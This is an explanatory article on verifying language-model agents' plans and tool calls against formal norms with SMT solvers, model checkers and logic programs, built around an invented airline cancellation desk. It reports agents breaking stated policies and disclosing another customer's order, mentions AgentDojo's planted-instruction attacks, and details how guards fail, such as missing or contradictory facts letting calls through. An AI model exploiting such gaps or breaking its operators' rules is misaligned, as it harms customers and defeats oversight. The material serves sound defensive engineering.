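# Checking language-model agents' plans against formal norms with solvers and model checkers

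## What it means to check an agent's plan against a norm

Checking an agent's plan against formal norms is a way to keep AI systems within rules that people have set. People first write the rules as logical formulas, usually with a model's help. A language model then writes a plan, and a separate program checks whether the planned actions would break any of the rules. If they would, the actions are blocked and the model tries again. The technique combines language models, which improvise well but follow rules inconsistently, with a much older family of programs used to prove properties of hardware and software.

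A language model only produces text, but it becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines such agents as systems in which the model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. A tool call is a short structured message that the model produces instead of ordinary prose, such as `cancel_reservation("RES123")`. The surrounding software recognizes the message, runs the matching function on a database or a payment service, and adds the result to the text the model is reading. Some tools only read data, such as one that looks up a booking, while others make changes that can be hard to undo.

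A norm is a rule saying what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. A plan is the actions an agent intends to take, either as one sequence or with branches that depend on what it finds out. A trace is the record of the actions it actually took, with their inputs and results. A faulty plan can be redrafted before the agent acts, but by the time a fault appears in the trace, a customer may already have lost a seat.

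### Why rules in the prompt guarantee nothing

Developers usually give an agent its rules by putting them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. This helps, but the rules are just more input text that makes some continuations more likely than others, and no step compares the chosen action with the rules. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) points out that the developer also has no way to confirm, before a tool call runs, that it meets every requirement.

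Agents often break rules that are available to them. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran four models as airline service agents with the policy in the prompt and no other safeguard. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept every formalized norm in 82% of 50 tasks, and two of the cheaper models did so in 58%. In the tests of *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents produced working patches in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable repository policies. Gathering the policies together raised the highest compliance rate to 71.2%.

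*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compares agents with and without the rules in their prompt. Agents violated policy in 286 of 300 risky cases without the rules and in 122 with them. The test withheld facts about the people and records involved, so some of the remaining violations come from missing information and would occur even if a model read its rules perfectly.

Correct actions earlier in a session don't guarantee that an agent will comply later, either. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 small open-weight models and found that after a model correctly acted on an item whose restriction had lapsed, it was more likely to act on the next item, which was still restricted. The main tests left the rule out of the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about prompting. A smaller telecom test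 did state a rule, which prohibited lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended, and all four models tested showed the same effect.

A second language model can judge the first, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents such a verifier and describes it as a probabilistic safeguard. A solver's answer, by contrast, always follows logically from the formulas, regardless of the conversation.

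### τ-bench and a running example

Researchers often try these methods on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from June 2024 whose current version is Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. In each task, a second language model plays a customer who wants, say, a different flight. The agent talks with this customer, reads and changes records through its tools, and has a policy document in its prompt. The original benchmark covered an airline and a shop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools, so the agent must sometimes talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. The airline matters most here. It has 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations, six tools that read and six that write, and a policy that Winston and colleagues count at 1,242 words.

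The benchmark grades an agent mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have left. This grade is objective and easy to compute, but it misses some breaches of the policy. If an agent cancels a trip without checking whether the passenger has already flown part of it, and the passenger has not, the database ends up correct and the task passes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) audited passed airline tasks and found that 25.4% of an ordinary agent's successful writes lacked a lookup that the policy required first. The best airline score among 142 models on OpenRouter's *Benchmarks*, 80.0% in November 2026, therefore measures task completion, and compliance with the policy has to be measured separately.

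The benchmark itself has had faults. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the original 50 tasks with known grading or specification problems. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to prevent the agent from solving the task. Sierra has since corrected tasks in all three domains, but score differences of a few points on the older versions deserve little weight.

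An invented airline desk, modelled on the τ-bench policy and much simpler, makes the procedure easier to follow. It has four norms:

- **R1.** Do not cancel a booking made more than 24 hours ago unless the airline cancelled the flight.
- **R2.** Before cancelling, check that the customer has not flown any leg of the trip.
- **R3.** After cancelling, send a confirmation before the conversation ends.
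- **R4.** If you have cancelled a booking wrongly, reinstate it and tell a supervisor.

A customer who booked 26 hours ago asks to cancel. The airline is still operating the flight and the customer has flown none of it, but the agent has to look up both facts. Under R1, the agent must refuse. The real policy has more ways to qualify, such as having a business-class ticket. The norms differ in what a checker has to examine. R1 depends on the facts at the moment of a single action, R2 on what happened earlier in the trace, and R3 on what must still happen. R4 is a duty after breach, which arises only once another norm has been broken.

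### The procedure, once through

The first step, formalization, is to write each norm as a formula. R1 becomes "if the agent cancels, then the booking is at most 24 hours old or the airline cancelled the flight". R2 takes more care because its English wording omits several details. The formula that He and colleagues wrote for a nearly identical rule requires that, before every cancellation, a check of flown status on the same reservation found nothing flown. They had a language model draft their formulas and then went through the policy by hand, clause by clause. The airline policy came to 24 formulas and took a few hours. Formalization also produces tool contracts, which state what must hold before the agent calls a tool and what the tool guarantees afterwards.

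Next the model drafts a plan. A plausible first attempt is to look up the booking, compute its age, cancel if the age is 24 hours or less, and otherwise refuse. This gives the right result for this customer.

The checking program still rejects the plan, because it examines every path, including the one this customer will never take. On the path for recent bookings, the plan cancels without checking for flown legs, which breaks R2, and then stops without a confirmation, which breaks R3. These violations have caused no harm because no tool has run yet.

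The model receives the finding, which identifies the norm and where the plan breaks it. It then adds the missing check and confirmation and resubmits the plan. Systems limit the number of attempts. He and colleagues allow eight retries, and Winston and colleagues, who test individual tool calls instead of whole plans, allow three before the agent hands control back to the user.

Once a plan passes, the agent carries it out. In our example, it does the lookup, finds an age of 26 hours, and politely refuses the customer's request. But the agent is still a language model and can deviate from the plan, so He et al. add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed action against the trace so far and can block it. Using both plan checking and the monitor, they recorded no breaches of formalized norms in 207 tasks.

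### The programs that do the checking

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, dates, categories and the like can all be true together. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".) To test the cancellation against R1, the software hands the solver four lines:

```
age = 26
airline_cancelled = false
cancel = true
if cancel, then (age ≤ 24 or airline_cancelled)
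```

No assignment of values makes all four formulas true, so the set is unsatisfiable and the system of Winston and colleagues would block the call. If the 26 were 20, the set would be satisfiable and the call would go through. After a block, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. If the file also held the fare and the customer's name, a smallest core would leave them out and contain only formulas that explain the block.

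A model checker suits norms about the order of events. It takes a system described by states and transitions and tests a property on every possible run. Suppose the conversation has the states *open*, *cancelled*, *confirmed* and *ended*. From *cancelled* it can move to *confirmed*, or directly to *ended* if the customer closes the chat. Under R3, no run may go from *cancelled* to *ended* without passing through *confirmed*. The model checker finds the run *open*, *cancelled*, *ended* and returns it as a counterexample, a specific run that violates the norm. SPIN and NuSMV, which Dantas and colleagues mention, are long-established model checkers.

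A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a program derives conclusions, often with exceptions and priorities. Part of the airline desk might read:

```
may_cancel      if age ≤ 24
may_cancel      if airline_cancelled
must_reinstate  if cancelled and not may_cancel
```

If the agent has already cancelled a 26-hour-old booking and there was no cancellation by the airline, the program cannot derive `may_cancel`. It therefore treats the permission as absent and derives `must_reinstate`, which is half of R4. SASY's *Policy Walkthrough*, a vendor's demonstration, uses this style for airline cancellation rules. It starts with a default that authorizes every action, then adds rules that override it.

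These tools overlap in practice. He et al. use Dafny, a program verifier that turns claims about every path through a program into formulas that a solver checks.

### Checking a plan and finding one

Logic-based programs can also produce plans. A classical planner takes a formal description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. He et al. contrast two earlier systems that differ in which component produces the plan. In LLM+P (2023), a classical planner produces it. In VeriPlan (2025), the language model proposes a schedule and the model checker PRISM tests it against the constraints, so only VeriPlan checks a language model's plan in the sense used here.

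A plan found by a solver is correct by construction relative to the description the solver was given, but that description must include everything that bears on the goal. A customer's request for "something in the morning, but not too early, and not through Chicago if you can help it" is hard to write in a planning language. A checker needs only the norms, the plan, and the facts and tool effects relevant to the norms. The rest can stay in ordinary language, which the language model handles well.

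A checker does not measure whether a plan is useful. An agent that apologizes and does nothing satisfies R1, R2 and R3 and never triggers R4. Refusing is correct for the 26-hour booking, but for a 20-hour booking the same refusal would pass the check while wrongly denying the customer's request. Nor can a checker supply a good plan when the model keeps drafting bad ones, even if a good plan exists. An agent that never does anything can reach 100% conformance, the share of tasks in which no formalized norm was broken. Dantas and colleagues therefore treat the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without breaking a norm, as the main measure of such systems.

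### What a verdict depends on

When a checker accepts a plan, it has shown that no run of the plan breaks a norm, provided that the formulas, the facts and the model of what the tools do are correct. Any one of these can be wrong independently of the others. One machine-generated encoding that Winston and colleagues tried allowed cancellations within 24 hours but never prohibited later ones, so the solver would have accepted a cancellation at 26 hours. In their system a language model also extracts the facts from the conversation, and if it misreads the booking time, the solver checks the plan against the wrong time. A missing fact can cause the same kind of error. Without the line `airline_cancelled = false`, the formulas in the example above become satisfiable, because the solver can then set `airline_cancelled` to true.

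He and colleagues verify plans on the assumption that each tool's contract describes the tool accurately. If the cancellation tool also cancelled the customer's return flight, and its contract omitted this, the proof would not account for the second cancellation. Their system aborts when a tool's result contradicts its contract, which catches some of these errors, but only after the call has run.

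*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a program that checked every write in the τ²-bench airline domain against a compiled set of rules. A replay of 100 conversations through those rules found no violating writes. However, the set omitted one rule of the airline's policy, that customers cannot pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, so the replay could not have detected a breach of that rule.

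## Turning obligations, prohibitions and permissions into testable conditions

A checker needs each norm written as a condition that a trace either meets or fails. The condition can refer only to what the trace records or what the checker can look up elsewhere. A plan with branches passes only if every trace it could produce meets the condition.

### A pattern for each kind of norm

Temporal logic has operators for order in time and can express each kind of norm in a short formula. In the table, a and b are actions, p is a fact and d is the event that marks a deadline. G means "at every point from now on", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then".

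| Norm | Condition on the trace | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: do not do a | a never happens | G ¬a |
| Obligation: after a, do b before d | whenever a happens, b follows before d does | G (a → (¬d U b)) |
| Ordering: do not do a before b | a does not happen until b has happened | ¬a W b |
| Permission: you may do a if p, otherwise not | a happens only when p is true | G (a → p) |

W is a weaker form of U ("until"). The formula ¬a W b also holds if neither a nor b ever happens. If the airline desk's R2 used U instead, the agent would have to check for flown legs in every conversation, even when nobody wants to cancel.

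A checker can't test a permission on its own, because an agent complies whether or not it uses the permission. A permission matters when it lifts a prohibition, which is why the last row contains "otherwise not". The faulty machine-written encoding described earlier included the permission but omitted the prohibition.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, handle exceptions the same way. Their rules are written in a language that lawyers and ethicists can read, and have the form "when this happens, respond within this time, unless this exception applies". One rule for a care robot says that when a patient asks for open curtains, the robot opens them within 30 minutes unless the patient is underdressed. Before checking, the "unless" clause is replaced by an extra condition on the trigger, that the patient is not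 underdressed. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, describes an equivalent procedure for permissions that override prohibitions. For both methods, someone must already have decided which rule takes precedence. Rules with explicit priorities are easier to write as logic programs, which a later section covers.

### The airline norms as formulas

The letters in the table stand for bare events and carry no booking numbers. Under ¬cancel W checked, a single check on any booking would clear the way to cancel every booking in the conversation. He and colleagues therefore write their norms in first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and compare their contents. In that style, the first three norms of the airline desk are:

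```
R1   ∀c:cancel.  age(c.id) ≤ 24  ∨  airline_cancelled(c.id)

R2   ∀c:cancel.  ∃d:check_flown.  d ≺ c  ∧  d.id = c.id  ∧  d.result = "none flown"

R3   ∀c:cancel.  ∃d:confirm.  c ≺ d  ∧  d.id = c.id
```

∀c:cancel means "for every call c to the cancellation tool", and ∃d:check_flown means "there is a call d to the tool that checks for flown legs". The sign ≺ means "came before", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The booking number passed to call c is c.id, and d.result is what call d returned. R2 therefore requires that, before every cancellation, a check on the same booking found no flown legs. In R3, the confirmation comes after the cancellation. R3 needs no separate deadline because the trace ends when the conversation does.

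R1, by contrast, mentions only facts and no earlier calls. In their version of the real airline rule, He and colleagues replace each fact with evidence for it. The agent must have looked up the booking, and either the lookup must show business class or insurance, or an earlier call must have computed an age of at most 24 hours or found that the airline had cancelled. An agent that cancels a 20-hour-old booking without computing its age satisfies R1 but breaks their version. Their flown-legs rule is also longer than R2 because the checking tool takes a list of flights, not a booking number. The formula therefore has to require a lookup of the booking and then a check on the flights it returned.

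### Decisions for whoever writes the formulas

Some norms concern things that a trace doesn't show. *PROBE* (2026) sets up a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies and turns 16 of them into fixed tests on tool inputs, tool outputs, the agent's replies and the database. The other four, which include getting the customer's explicit confirmation and not disclosing internal prices, depend on what a message means, and a language model helped judge them during training.

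Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, made confirmation visible in the trace by adding a tool, `action_confirmed`, that only records the customer's approval. A norm can then require that record before, for example, an order is cancelled. But because the agent calls the tool, the formula tests whether the agent recorded consent, which is weaker than testing whether the customer gave it.

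The builder also has to choose which actions count. *NOMOS* (2026) counts violations only among calls that change data, which excludes lookups. That suits R1, but a privacy norm has to cover lookups too, because a lookup can be the harmful act. In one of Kamath and colleagues' retail tests, an agent supervised by a language-model judge called DynaGuard still fetched an order and disclosed its details before identifying the customer.

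Most obligations need a more precise time than "at some point". Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, remark that in real life there would be a time limit. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) includes the limit in the definition, so a violation arises when the deadline event occurs if the agent has not acted before then. Its logic can't represent two obligations with different deadlines at once, which would be awkward when a customer has two open requests.

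A deadline norm also needs a starting point. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) points out that an action taken before the norm became active can otherwise wrongly satisfy it. If R3 required only a confirmation somewhere in the trace, one sent for a seat change on the same booking ten minutes before the cancellation would satisfy it. The condition c ≺ d rules this out. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a notation, O(α < ρ < δ), in which the required action ρ must occur after the trigger α and before the deadline δ.

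R1 to R3 allow any action they don't exclude, so an agent at this desk could issue travel vouchers without limit. The τ²-bench rule set in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* has the same default. Each of its 16 rules denies something, and any write that none of them denies goes through. A builder can reverse the default by listing the allowed actions and blocking the rest. He et al. offer a strict mode in which the agent may take only the steps that its verified plan provides for, but this can block harmless actions. In their example, a customer wants one booking cancelled and another looked up, and strict mode blocks the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

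Missing facts also need a default. In the solver example earlier, leaving out the line `airline_cancelled = false` let a 26-hour cancellation through. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) explains that answer set programming, a form of logic programming, has two kinds of "not". Default negation, `not p`, is true when the program can't prove p, while strong negation, `-p`, is true only when the program can prove p false. If R1 uses default negation, the missing record counts as "the airline did not cancel", and the checker rejects the cancellation. Requiring evidence of an airline cancellation in the trace has the same effect, since no call found a cancelled flight.

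### Safety and liveness

R1 and R2 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A trace breaches such a property at a definite step, and no later action can undo the breach. R3 is a liveness property, which requires that something does happen. An unconfirmed cancellation does not breach R3 immediately, because the confirmation may be the next call. It becomes a breach only when the deadline passes or the trace ends without a confirmation.

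(Strictly, the distinction belongs to runs that may go on forever, where no finite stretch of events can break a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the property into a safety property. Work on agents uses the word more loosely, for duties that a checker can settle only at the end of a task.)

The monitor of He and colleagues treats safety and liveness norms differently. Before each call, it tests the safety norms that mention that call. If a norm depends on the call's result, the monitor tests it again once the result is in. It tests liveness norms when the task ends. Only two of the 98 formulas they list for three benchmarks require a later action, namely that the agent read a file back after writing or editing it. All 24 airline formulas depend only on an action itself or on what came before it, so a monitor can enforce them by refusing the offending call. A guard that approves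 or blocks single actions can stop a write that lacks a prior read, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards, because there is no offending call to refuse.

To handle unfinished duties, Kamath and colleagues use a solver to check whether any continuation of the trace so far satisfies every norm. After an unconfirmed cancellation, such a continuation still exists, so the agent carries on. If the agent then tries to finish, the system adds an end marker, after which no more calls can occur. The formulas are now unsatisfiable because no continuation satisfies every norm, and the system records that the session ended in error.

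### Where a value came from and what the database holds

An agent can call the right tools in the right order and still pass an invented number to one of them. He and colleagues address this with value-flow rules, which constrain where an input came from. Their example is that a refund must derive from a reservation the agent actually looked up:

```
∀c:refund.  ∃d:get_reservation.  d.result ⤳ c.amount  ∧  d.id = c.id
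```

The arrow ⤳ means "flows into". Here, the amount passed to the refund tool must depend on data that the lookup returned. To check this, the software keeps a set of labels for every variable, naming the tools whose results contributed to its current value. If the plan sets `amount = resv.price - fee`, `amount` gets the labels of `resv` and `fee`, including the one for the reservation lookup. If the plan sets `amount = 300`, its label set is empty and the refund fails the test, even if 300 is the right figure.

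The labels name the tool but not the individual call, so a plan that looks up bookings A and B and then refunds A with B's price would pass, because A was looked up and the amount came from a lookup. The test would also accept a refund of double the ticket price, since that amount still derives from the reservation. Checking the amount requires arithmetic, as in the compensation rule among the 24 airline formulas, which sets the sum at $100 or $50 per passenger. As listed, that rule doesn't reserve the higher figure for cancelled flights. The refund rule is an illustration and not one of the 24 formulas, which compare values directly, for instance by requiring that the booking number in a cancellation match one in an earlier lookup.

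Other norms depend on records that never appear in the trace. The retail policy in τ-bench says that the agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. Slightly simplified, Kamath and colleagues write it for order lookups like this:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o),   True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
  output(f) ≠ "Error: user not found"
    and state(order_belongs_to(o)) = output(f)
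    and state(exists_order(o)) = true
)
```

The predicate's four parts are, in order, the call that the norm guards, a condition on when the norm applies (here, always), the call that must have come earlier, and a condition that links the two calls. `output(f)` is what the earlier call returned, in this case the customer's ID. `state(...)` runs a read-only query on the shop's records just before the guarded call.

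Without the ownership condition, customers who had identified themselves could open anyone's orders. In one adversarial test, a customer gave her own details truthfully and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. An agent under AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor, requested the order. With the state condition in place, the system rejected the request. Such conditions work only if tool developers supply the queries and no other process changes the records between the query and the call. They also can't refer to the result of a call that has not run yet.

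### What is lost when "ought" becomes a constraint

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has an operator for "it ought to be that p", a statement that can be true while p is false. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a driver is obliged to pay a parking fine but doesn't. R1 to R3 contain no such operator. R1 means only that every cancelled booking was recent or had been cancelled by the airline. If the agent has already cancelled a 26-hour-old booking, R1 is false of the trace, and a solver given both R1 and the trace finds a contradiction. Nothing marks R1 as a requirement and the trace as a record of events, so a breach can show up only as a failed test or an inconsistency.

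The translation also merges norms that deontic logic distinguishes. In the encoding of Gupta and colleagues, "It ought to be that, if you cancel, you confirm" and "if you cancel, you ought to confirm" become the same constraint, which rejects any case with a cancellation and no confirmation. This is harmless when testing a finished trace, but it matters when someone wants to know what the agent must do after cancelling, because cancelling creates a duty only under the second norm.

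For Governatori, the central problem is that people can violate a norm without making the system inconsistent, and legal systems often prescribe what must happen after a violation. Suppose a builder writes a prohibition as G ¬A and adds the remedy "if G ¬A holds and A happens, do B". The remedy never applies, because G ¬A is true only if A is false now. R4 has this form, so it needs the separate treatment given later.

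Permissions are also hard to turn into testable conditions. Deontic logic usually defines a permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, which in temporal logic becomes "at some point A happens". Governatori tests this reading on a fictional privacy act. The act requires a court order to collect personal data, but excuses the offence if the illegally collected data is destroyed unread. Only those permitted to collect personal data may collect medical data. In his example, an organization without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal data unread. Its conduct satisfies the formulas, although about a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical data was illegal.

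Alechina and colleagues reply that the problem is those particular formulas, which wrongly treat "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They use ordinary temporal logic to sort every possible run into fully compliant, weakly compliant (every breach is remedied) or violating, and correctly classify the organization's run as violating. Governatori had already granted that such formulas were possible, but objected that people must first work out by hand which norms apply when, so the formulas only encode their answer.

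For checking agents, writing exceptions into the conditions of other rules works well enough in the common case of a short policy that rarely changes. With an airline policy of a few dozen clauses, for example, someone can work through the exceptions once. The method causes trouble when the policy does change, because whoever amends it has to find each exception inside the condition of another rule.

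## Testing a proposed action with an SMT solver

R1 depends only on facts at the moment of cancellation, so a program can test it one tool call at a time. Winston and colleagues built a checker that does this. When the agent proposes a tool call, the checker gives the policy and the facts to a solver and runs the call only if the solver finds no conflict between them.

### From the conversation to a verdict

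Before any customer arrives, the developer prepares the policy and a schema. The policy is a set of formulas in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. Winston and colleagues used a language model, under human guidance, to help draft these formulas, which stay the same in every conversation. The schema lists the variables the policy needs for each tool. For cancellations at the invented airline desk, these are the age of the booking and whether the airline cancelled the flight.

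When the agent proposes a cancellation, a language model reads the conversation and fills in values for those variables. The software adds the values to the policy, along with an assertion that the call is permitted, and passes everything to Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. If all the formulas can be true together, the call goes ahead; otherwise, the software blocks it.

In a simplified version of this scheme, the file for the customer who booked 26 hours ago looks like this:

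```
; the policy
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const may_cancel Bool)
(assert (! (=> may_cancel
               (or (<= age 24) airline_cancelled)) :named R1))

; values taken from the conversation
(assert (! (= age 26) :named booking_age))
(assert (! (not airline_cancelled) :named airline_status))

; the proposed call
(assert (! may_cancel :named call))

(check-sat)                          ; answer: unsat
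```

SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so `(<= age 24)` means "age is at most 24". The arrow `=>` means "if ... then", and `:named` attaches a label to a formula. Z3 returns `unsat`, so the software blocks the cancellation.

Bjørner and Nachmanson's *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* describes how Z3 combines two kinds of reasoning. One component assigns true or false to individual statements, and specialized components check whether those assignments are arithmetically possible. In the example, `call` makes `may_cancel` true, so R1 requires a recent booking or an airline cancellation. The formula `airline_status` rules out an airline cancellation, which leaves `age ≤ 24`, and the arithmetic component finds that this conflicts with `age = 26`. In a larger problem, Z3 might respond to the conflict by changing an earlier guess, but it has made no guesses here, so no solution exists.

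R1 has to state that the permission implies its conditions. Reversing the implication would leave the same gap as in the faulty encoding described earlier, so the file would be satisfiable at any age.

The schema needs careful wording too, because a language model has to fill it in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related check for chatbot answers, and its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, the description of an employee's length of service should specify complete months and explain how to convert years. At the airline desk, the description should specify how to round hours. If the language model rounds 24 hours and 40 minutes down to 24, R1 allows the cancellation.

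### Can the rules be satisfied, or can the call break one?

Suppose the agent has looked up the booking's age but nobody has established whether the airline cancelled the flight. The file then lacks the line labelled `airline_status`, so the solver can set `airline_cancelled` to true and return `sat`, as in the earlier example. The scheme of Winston and colleagues leaves such variables unconstrained, so it allows the call.

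The logic is correct, but the file asks the wrong question for a guard. It asks whether the rules can be satisfied, when the developer wants to know whether this call can break a rule. To ask that instead, the developer asserts the known facts together with the negation of R1's condition:

```
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(assert (= age 26))
(assert (not (or (<= age 24) airline_cancelled)))
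(check-sat)                          ; answer: sat
(get-value (airline_cancelled))      ; answer: false
```

The answers now have the opposite meaning. `sat` means the solver has found a case in which the call breaks R1, here the case where the airline is still operating the flight, so the software should block the call. `unsat` means no such case exists and the call can go ahead. The language's reference document, SMT-LIB (2026), mentions the same technique for checking that p implies q by asserting p and "not q" and testing for satisfiability. When several norms apply to a call, the developer asserts that at least one of them is false.

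The two questions lead to the same verdict when the facts are complete and consistent, but they can differ when a fact is missing or two facts conflict:

| What the checker has been told | Can the rules be satisfied? | Can this call break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20, airline status unknown | Yes, allow | No, allow |
| Age 26, airline did not cancel | No, block | Yes, block |
| Age 26, airline cancelled | Yes, allow | No, allow |
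| Age 26, airline status unknown | Yes, **allow** | Yes, **block** |
| Age 26 and also age 20 | No, **block** | No, **allow** |

The last row shows a weakness of the second question. Suppose the customer claims to have booked 20 hours ago, the record shows 26, and the language model passes both figures to the solver. No case fits both figures, so the solver can't find a violating case and returns `unsat`. Software that reads `unsat` as "no violation possible" then allows the call. To prevent this, the developer can first test whether the facts are satisfiable on their own. AWS has a separate result, IMPOSSIBLE, for premises that contradict each other or the policy.

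In the complete cases, both values are known, so one line of ordinary code gives the same verdict on R1 as a solver. The gate in *NOMOS* evaluates each condition directly, without a solver, in microseconds. A solver is more useful when some values are unknown, or when several norms limit the same quantity and the task is to work out what they allow together.

Asking whether the rules can be satisfied suits problems where the solver is meant to choose the open values. In *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024), a language model writes a planning problem as constraints, and an SMT solver then finds the plan. In one problem, the solver chooses how many beans a coffee company should ship from three suppliers to two roasteries. A missing constraint can still lead to a wrong answer. The paper mentions that it is easy to overlook the constraint that amounts can't be negative, without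 which the solver could reduce the cost by choosing negative shipments.

Asking whether a call can break a rule is useful for guards and for finding mistakes in the rules themselves. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that generates compliance tests for agents, writes both its checks and its model of the tools' behavior as formulas. It then uses Z3 to search for a trace that passes every check but is impossible under the tool model, and for one that is possible under the model but fails a check. A trace of the first kind suggests that the checks are too weak or the model is too strict.

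### Facts that nobody has established

Blocking every call when a fact is missing is safe but often unhelpful. A customer whose flight was cancelled by the airline should be able to cancel the booking, and the agent could confirm the airline's cancellation with one lookup. The software can detect such cases by checking both whether the call can satisfy all the rules and whether it can break one. If both are possible, the verdict depends on information the checker doesn't have.

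AWS's product makes this distinction for statements in a chatbot's answer. A claim is VALID if the policy and the premises prove it, INVALID if they contradict it, and SATISFIABLE if it could be true or false. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes a policy that grants parental leave to employees who have worked for a year and submitted a form. An answer that mentions two years of service but no form is SATISFIABLE. For such a claim, the software returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, so the developer can compare them to find the missing condition. For the 26-hour booking, the scenarios would differ in `airline_cancelled`, and the agent would know to look up the flight. AWS also suggests serving a SATISFIABLE answer with a caveat, which may be enough for advice about parental leave but not for a cancellation that the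 agent can't undo.

When a lookup isn't possible, the wording of a rule can determine whether a call is blocked. *NOMOS* has preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds, and prohibitions, which block a call while some condition holds, so a missing fact blocks the call under a precondition but not under a prohibition. For example, "Cancel only once a lookup shows that the booking qualifies" and "do not cancel if a lookup shows that it doesn't" have the same effect after the lookup, but before it only the first blocks the cancellation. The system therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

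A prohibition can also fail because it reads a value that the tool never supplies. This happened when *NOMOS* was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent. In the workplace-chat tasks, one prohibition read an argument called `recipient` that the guarded tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. A replacement that read the tool's actual target cut the attacks that succeeded through an executed call from 15 of 105 to none, but it cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The replacement also refused any target the user hadn't named, so a milder rule might have reduced success on ordinary tasks less.

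Facts also need a reliable source. The language model that fills in the schema reads a conversation that may contain the agent's own mistakes. *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claim that a customer approved a payment isn't enough. But the user's messages are reliable only for some facts. A customer is the right source for whether they consented, but has a reason to misstate when they booked.

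The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* avoids extraction by checking each write against the current database just before the write runs. This also catches facts that have changed since the agent looked them up. For example, a booking that was 23 hours and 55 minutes old at the lookup may be past a 24-hour limit ten minutes later. Consent can also expire. In *NOMOS*, a confirmation covers only one attempt at the write it approved, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed call.

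Division can produce an unspecified result even when every variable has a value. Suppose a norm limits compensation to $100 per passenger and the developer writes it as `total / passengers ≤ 100`. If the language model extracts zero passengers, the formula divides by zero. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, a guide to Z3, explains that Z3 allows this but doesn't specify the result. The solver can choose any result that satisfies the limit, so a satisfiability check would approve any payment. The guide recommends using an if-then-else expression to set the result explicitly. Writing the limit as `total ≤ 100 × passengers` avoids the division.

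### What an unsatisfiable core explains

When the solver returns `unsat`, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, provided that the developer has switched this option on. For the complete 26-hour file, the core is:

```
(R1 booking_age airline_status call)
```

These four formulas can't all be true. R1 is a rule and `call` is the agent's proposal, so if both facts are right, the agent has to drop the call. The core doesn't establish whether the facts are right, but it narrows down which ones are worth checking. Winston and colleagues include the core in the prompt when the agent tries again.

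The real airline rule produces longer cores because there are more ways to qualify. In the policy that Barres and colleagues use, a trip can't be cancelled once the customer has flown any part of it. Otherwise it qualifies if the booking is recent, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. As a formula, this is:

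```
(=> may_cancel
    (and (not flown)
         (or (<= age 24) airline_cancelled business
             (and insured reason_covered))))
```

When an unflown trip doesn't qualify, the core has to rule out all four alternatives. For an uninsured economy passenger with a 26-hour-old booking, a smallest core contains the rule, the call and four facts. If the customer has flown the first leg, the rule, the call and `flown` are enough.

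If a trip is partly flown and also fails every alternative, the solver can return either explanation, because one conflict is enough to make the formulas unsatisfiable. A core may therefore omit some of what is wrong with a call. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a page in the documentation of another solver, cvc5, explains that solvers usually try to make cores small but don't guarantee the smallest. SMT-LIB also leaves unlabelled formulas out of the core. If the developer puts the whole policy under one label, the core can show only that the policy as a whole forbids the call.

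If the solver checks whether the call can break a rule, a blocked call comes with a violating case instead of a core, because the answer is `sat`. An approved call can come with a core, which lists the facts and rules that make a violation impossible. For a 20-hour-old booking, the core would contain the booking's age and the negated rule but not the airline's status. The core is useful for audits because it records why the software allowed the call.

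### Unknown answers and hard formulas

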